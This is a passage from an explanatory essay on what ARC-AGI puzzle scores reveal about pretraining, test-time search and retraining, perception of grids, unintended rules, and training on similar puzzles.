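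The result came from the whole system, however, not just from search. Greenblatt also prompted GPT-4o to reason before writing each program, gave it worked examples and described the grids in more helpful ways. Running each program showed exactly whether it solved the task's examples, a check that a model answering directly doesn't have. Pretraining still mattered, since a few thousand attempts would be of little use if the model's guesses were no better than random code.

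A similar loop also helps models that already reason. The company Poetiq used one with Gemini 3 Pro to reach 54% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report that the model alone scored 31%, and that the loop raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They add that such loops still need a model that knows enough about the kind of task, and that the ones they had seen were specific to one domain.

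Test-time training changes the network itself. A developer briefly trains a pretrained model on a single puzzle's example pairs, then asks it for the missing grid. The adjusted network serves the same purpose for that puzzle as a program does in Greenblatt's method. Because a puzzle has only a few pairs, contestants commonly make more by rotating the grids or swapping colours, which leaves most rules intact.

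This technique produced the best scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests. It reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024, according to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. In 2025, Nvidia's team NVARC won with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a 4-billion-parameter model at about $0.20 per puzzle. GPT-4.5 cost $0.29 per puzzle and solved at most one in 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Adapting a small model to each puzzle evidently worked better than relying on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

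The contest scores do not isolate the effect of retraining, though, because NVARC also trained its model on large numbers of artificial puzzles beforehand. A general-purpose model that has seen fewer puzzles might gain less from the same retraining. To measure the effect of retraining alone, a team would have to run its finished system without that step.

### Solvers without pretraining

Two small networks do without a pretrained language model. One, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, as Chollet and colleagues report. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 25,000 times as many, and scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1.

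The network holds the puzzle, its current answer and a block of numbers that serves as working memory. In each cycle, it updates the memory several times using all three, then uses the memory to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. The network generates no text, so any gain from repetition cannot depend on reasoning in language.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and it learns from nothing except the puzzle in front of it. A new network starts with random values for each puzzle and trains for about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The method follows the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the rule *R* that makes the following total as small as possible for the data *D*:

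L(R) + L(D | R)

L(R) is the length of the rule, and L(D | R) is the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from the rule. In the falling-cells puzzle, a list of every output cell needs no rule but is long. The rule "Coloured cells fall until something stops them" is short and gives the correct output in both pairs. A more complicated rule might fit both pairs equally well, but it would take longer to state.

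Trying every possible rule would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a loss function, a measure of error that training gradually reduces, as a stand-in for the total length. As the network finds a more compact description of the grids, it also fills in the missing grid. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about twice GPT-4.5's percentage, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison with GPT-4.5 slightly overstates CompressARC's lead, because the 20% is for the public evaluation puzzles, which are easier than the private ones.

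These networks show that a system can beat GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-1 without pretraining on text. They are weaker evidence about what pretraining does for a language model. The puzzles require no language or facts, so skipping pretraining hurts a specialised network less here than it would on almost any other task. Its designers can also build in some of the necessary knowledge, as CompressARC does by treating puzzles that differ only in their choice of colours as equivalent. On ARC-AGI-2, both networks scored far below the pretrained reasoning models of 2026, and CompressARC's 4% is below the 5% that Chollet and colleagues consider meaningful.

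### Changing the amount of pretraining

Resolving the disagreement between Chollet and OpenAI needs a different experiment. A laboratory would pretrain several models of different sizes on the same kind of data, give each the same reinforcement learning and reasoning time, and test them all on ARC-AGI. If Chollet is right, the scores should hardly rise with model size.

No laboratory appears to have published such a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* studies the same factors for another purpose. It examines how pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute affect monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

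Better pretraining may also strengthen a model's ability to reason without writing anything down, which GPT-4.5 relied on when it answered the ARC puzzles directly. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 1% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 55%. If pretraining does strengthen this ability, it could explain part of that rise, and GPT-4.5's 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 may have been an early point on a rising curve. Even then, the improvement need not come from larger models, because pretraining also improves through better data and methods.

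## What the puzzles measure: perception, training data and knowledge

A model's ARC-AGI score can understate its ability to infer rules if the model misreads the grids, or overstate that ability if the model has practised on thousands of similar puzzles. This matters to the argument about GPT-4.5, which assumes that the scores track fluid intelligence.

### Reading the grid

In the falling-cells puzzle, a person sees at a glance that a cell has empty space below it. A language model receives the rows one after another, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are 30 numbers apart. To examine how much this matters, Mikel Bober-Irizar, who researches ARC solvers, sorted 400 public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (December 2024). Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled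 above 512 cells, while o3 coped with perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that learns to handle puzzles of that size can suddenly solve much of the set. In a study that gave each puzzle to about ten online workers, however, a puzzle's size did not predict how hard people found it.

Large puzzles might still require more reasoning from a machine. To test this, Bober-Irizar duplicated every row and column, which turns each cell into a two-by-two block and leaves the rule much the same. The small reasoning model o1-mini solved only 8 of 39 enlarged puzzles, although it had solved each one twice at its normal size. It had therefore already shown that it could infer the rules, but it may have misread the larger grids or lost its place while writing a longer answer.

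Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC-AGI may understate the reasoning of older models and overstate o3's improvement. He wrote before GPT-4.5 came out, but GPT-4, another non-reasoning model, had similar trouble. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 of the most straightforward puzzles when given them as text, and that the sequential format affected its ability to identify objects. GPT-4.5 therefore probably failed some puzzles because it lost track of the grid, though nobody knows how many. It is fair to expect AGI to cope with an awkward format, but failures to keep track of cells are little evidence about whether pretraining can produce the ability to infer new rules.

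Showing the models pictures does not solve the problem. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles, each about a simple concept such as "inside and outside". The team includes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who helped create ConceptARC. The table shows the share of grids each model got exactly right on a single attempt at medium effort.

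| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73% | – |

Text is an awkward format for these puzzles, but the models did far better with it than with images, and ARC Prize gave GPT-4.5 text. The image results also show that a score can understate how well a model grasps the rules. With images and Python tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

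In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate perceiving the pictures from inferring the rule. A model first described each picture without seeing the others, so it could not work out the rule by comparing them. It then received the whole puzzle along with the descriptions. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13%. The team also examined 50 of the puzzles by hand. GPT-4o had failed 44 of them when it was not given descriptions, and the team attributed 39 of those failures to misperception.

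Better perception would not have fixed all 39 perception errors, because the team assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong. With the descriptions, perception errors fell to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, and GPT-4o still failed 37 of the 50 puzzles. Writing descriptions also takes extra computation when the model answers. A reasoning model can describe the grids in its chain of thought, so part of o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 may have come from reading the puzzles more accurately.

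Other researchers have built the visual structure into the network itself. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats a puzzle as a picture to turn into another picture. The network reads the grid in small patches and records each patch's row and column, which preserves the information about which cells touch vertically. It has 18 million parameters and was trained only on ARC data, about 400,000 example pairs. After roughly 70 seconds of retraining on each new puzzle, it solved 54.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Several such networks combined reached 60.4%, about the human average.

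That is more than five times GPT-4.5's score, though on easier puzzles. The retraining and the practice on ARC data contributed too, so the result does not show how GPT-4.5 would have done with better vision. A visual design also has limits. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles based on ConceptARC's concepts. On these, Hu and colleagues' network, trained from scratch on generated puzzles, got 17.6% of answers right, while the pretrained reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5%.

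Models still struggled with perception in the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes most wasted moves to misread scenes rather than bad planning. For example, a model given bare coordinates mistook a working move gauge for decoration. The paper compared formats on only the opening screens of two games, so that comparison is limited evidence.

### Right answers from unintended rules

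A model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designer intended. Beger and colleagues asked each model to state its rule along with its answer, then judged the rules by hand. With text input, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the arbitrary number that encodes each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

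The figure for people is uncertain because about 19% of the rules behind their correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If many of those rules were unintended, the difference between people and o3 would be much smaller. But the wording of the rules supports the finding, since people wrote more often about objects and shapes, while models wrote more often about cells, rows and values.

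Unintended rules cannot explain the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. If 27% of o3's correct answers on ARC-AGI-1 also relied on such rules, excluding them would lower its medium-effort score from 53% to about 39%, which is still nearly four times GPT-4.5's score with no answers excluded.

ARC-AGI puzzles usually have only one or two test inputs, so a model can get full credit for a rule that would fail on other inputs. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their puzzles ten test inputs. Every model solved all ten on fewer than 24% of the puzzles, though the best model got 63.5% of individual inputs right. Yet the models had apparently learned more than shortcuts, because their internal representations were similar for puzzles that call for the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the rules and scenes differed considerably.

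### Practice on similar puzzles

Developers train models on ARC puzzles, as OpenAI did with o3-preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. On 24 November 2025 Anthropic corrected this to say that it had trained the model on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and evaluation sets. It had not trained on the semi-private set, on which Opus 4.5 scored 80.0%. Anthropic also said that it did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2, though that test takes its public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

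Chollet and colleagues found a trace of ARC data in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's prompt does not mention ARC or specify which colour each digit stands for, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which follows ARC's colour code. The training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. This does not mean that it included the scored puzzles or that Google trained the model for the test.

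Familiarity with the format may raise scores. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "&" for 2, which left the puzzles' rules unchanged. Over two runs on the public puzzles, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles, but part of it could also come from how the model splits the symbols into tokens. GPT-5.2 still kept most of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

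The ARC Prize Foundation suspects something more thorough than exposure to the public puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a training loop that could raise scores on hidden puzzles without any leak. Applied to the falling-cells puzzle, it would go like this:

1. A developer has a model write new puzzles of the same general kind. In some of them the cells rise or slide left, and in others they take the colour of whatever they land on.
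2. The model tries to solve each puzzle and writes out its reasoning.
3. A program checks the answers, which is easy because a grid either matches the solution or does not.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process with the improved model.

After a model has practised on millions of puzzles, few rules in the hidden set will differ much from ones it has seen. If a hidden puzzle has falling cells that change colour, the model can follow a familiar line of reasoning instead of devising a new one. Its score rises, but it may be no better at kinds of problems it has not practised. The Foundation calls this dense sampling of the task space and believes it has happened to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

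Puzzles for such a loop are easy to produce. Mondorf and colleagues built a generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action into a short program. The program produces as many examples and correct answers as needed. When they reviewed the puzzles by hand, only 6.2% had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples.

Developers can reply that the scored puzzles were never published. That is a good answer to the charge that models memorized the solutions, though puzzles may have leaked through company interfaces. It does not answer the dense-sampling argument, which requires only that the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones.

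Keeping puzzles secret seems to have made some difference. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq observed many models scoring much lower on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. A likely cause is that the public puzzles were in the models' training data, though on ARC-AGI-1 the public evaluation puzzles were also easier.

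Chollet and colleagues say they cannot quantify how much dense sampling affects scores, and they still credit reasoning models with some fluid intelligence. Practice on many puzzles might also improve a model's general reasoning, in which case part of the increase in scores would be real progress.

If the Foundation is right, the gap between GPT-4.5's scores and those of 2026 models is a poor measure of what reasoning adds, since the newer models probably had far more practice. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that dense enough practice could remove the need for test-time adaptation. That could explain how GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-2 without written reasoning. If so, GPT-4.5 might also have scored well above 10% with the same practice, without being larger or better at unfamiliar problems.

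### Knowledge coverage

In the Foundation's January 2026 report on the previous year's contest, Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task when the pretraining data covers the relevant knowledge and the task provides a way to check answers. They think human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge in the same way.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 contest as confirmation, because the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach their score. This is modest support, since a small contest model may need more training examples than a large commercial one. The survey also notes that larger models score higher on each version of the test, but that nobody can tell whether they reason better or were trained on more relevant data.

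The claim that reasoning works only where training has covered the subject qualifies Chollet's 2025 view that language models already had more than enough knowledge. If that is true, pretraining contributes to every reasoning model's score. This brings the Foundation closer to Mark Chen's position.

But a larger model doesn't necessarily have wider coverage. A bigger network trained on a larger amount of general text may learn little about grid puzzles, while NVARC's small model was trained on them intensively. The Foundation can therefore accept that pretraining data matters and still deny that making GPT-4.5 larger would have helped much.

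The Foundation has not withdrawn its main claim. *ARC-AGI-3* still says that models without test-time adaptation can only retrieve and interpolate between patterns from their training data, and it calls test-time reasoning the key innovation. The two positions are compatible if a model needs both knowledge and reasoning.

*ARC-AGI-3* states that no prior knowledge or learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, yet it also argues that training on similar puzzles has probably raised scores. The second claim is harder to reconcile with the puzzles' original purpose. If such training helps, GPT-4.5 may have scored low partly because it had little practice with grid puzzles. There is also a risk that every result will be interpreted in the Foundation's favour, with low scores attributed to a lack of fluid intelligence and high scores to training on similar puzzles. To avoid this, researchers would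 need to measure models' exposure to similar puzzles separately from their scores.

The Foundation's remedy is to make hidden tests less like anything public. For ARC-AGI-3, it requires each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers consider two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

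Leading models scored below 1% on these games in March 2026, but GPT-6 Astra did far better later that year, even under the standard harness. Either OpenAI had covered this kind of game in training within months, or the model could adapt to unfamiliar games better than the knowledge-coverage claim suggests.
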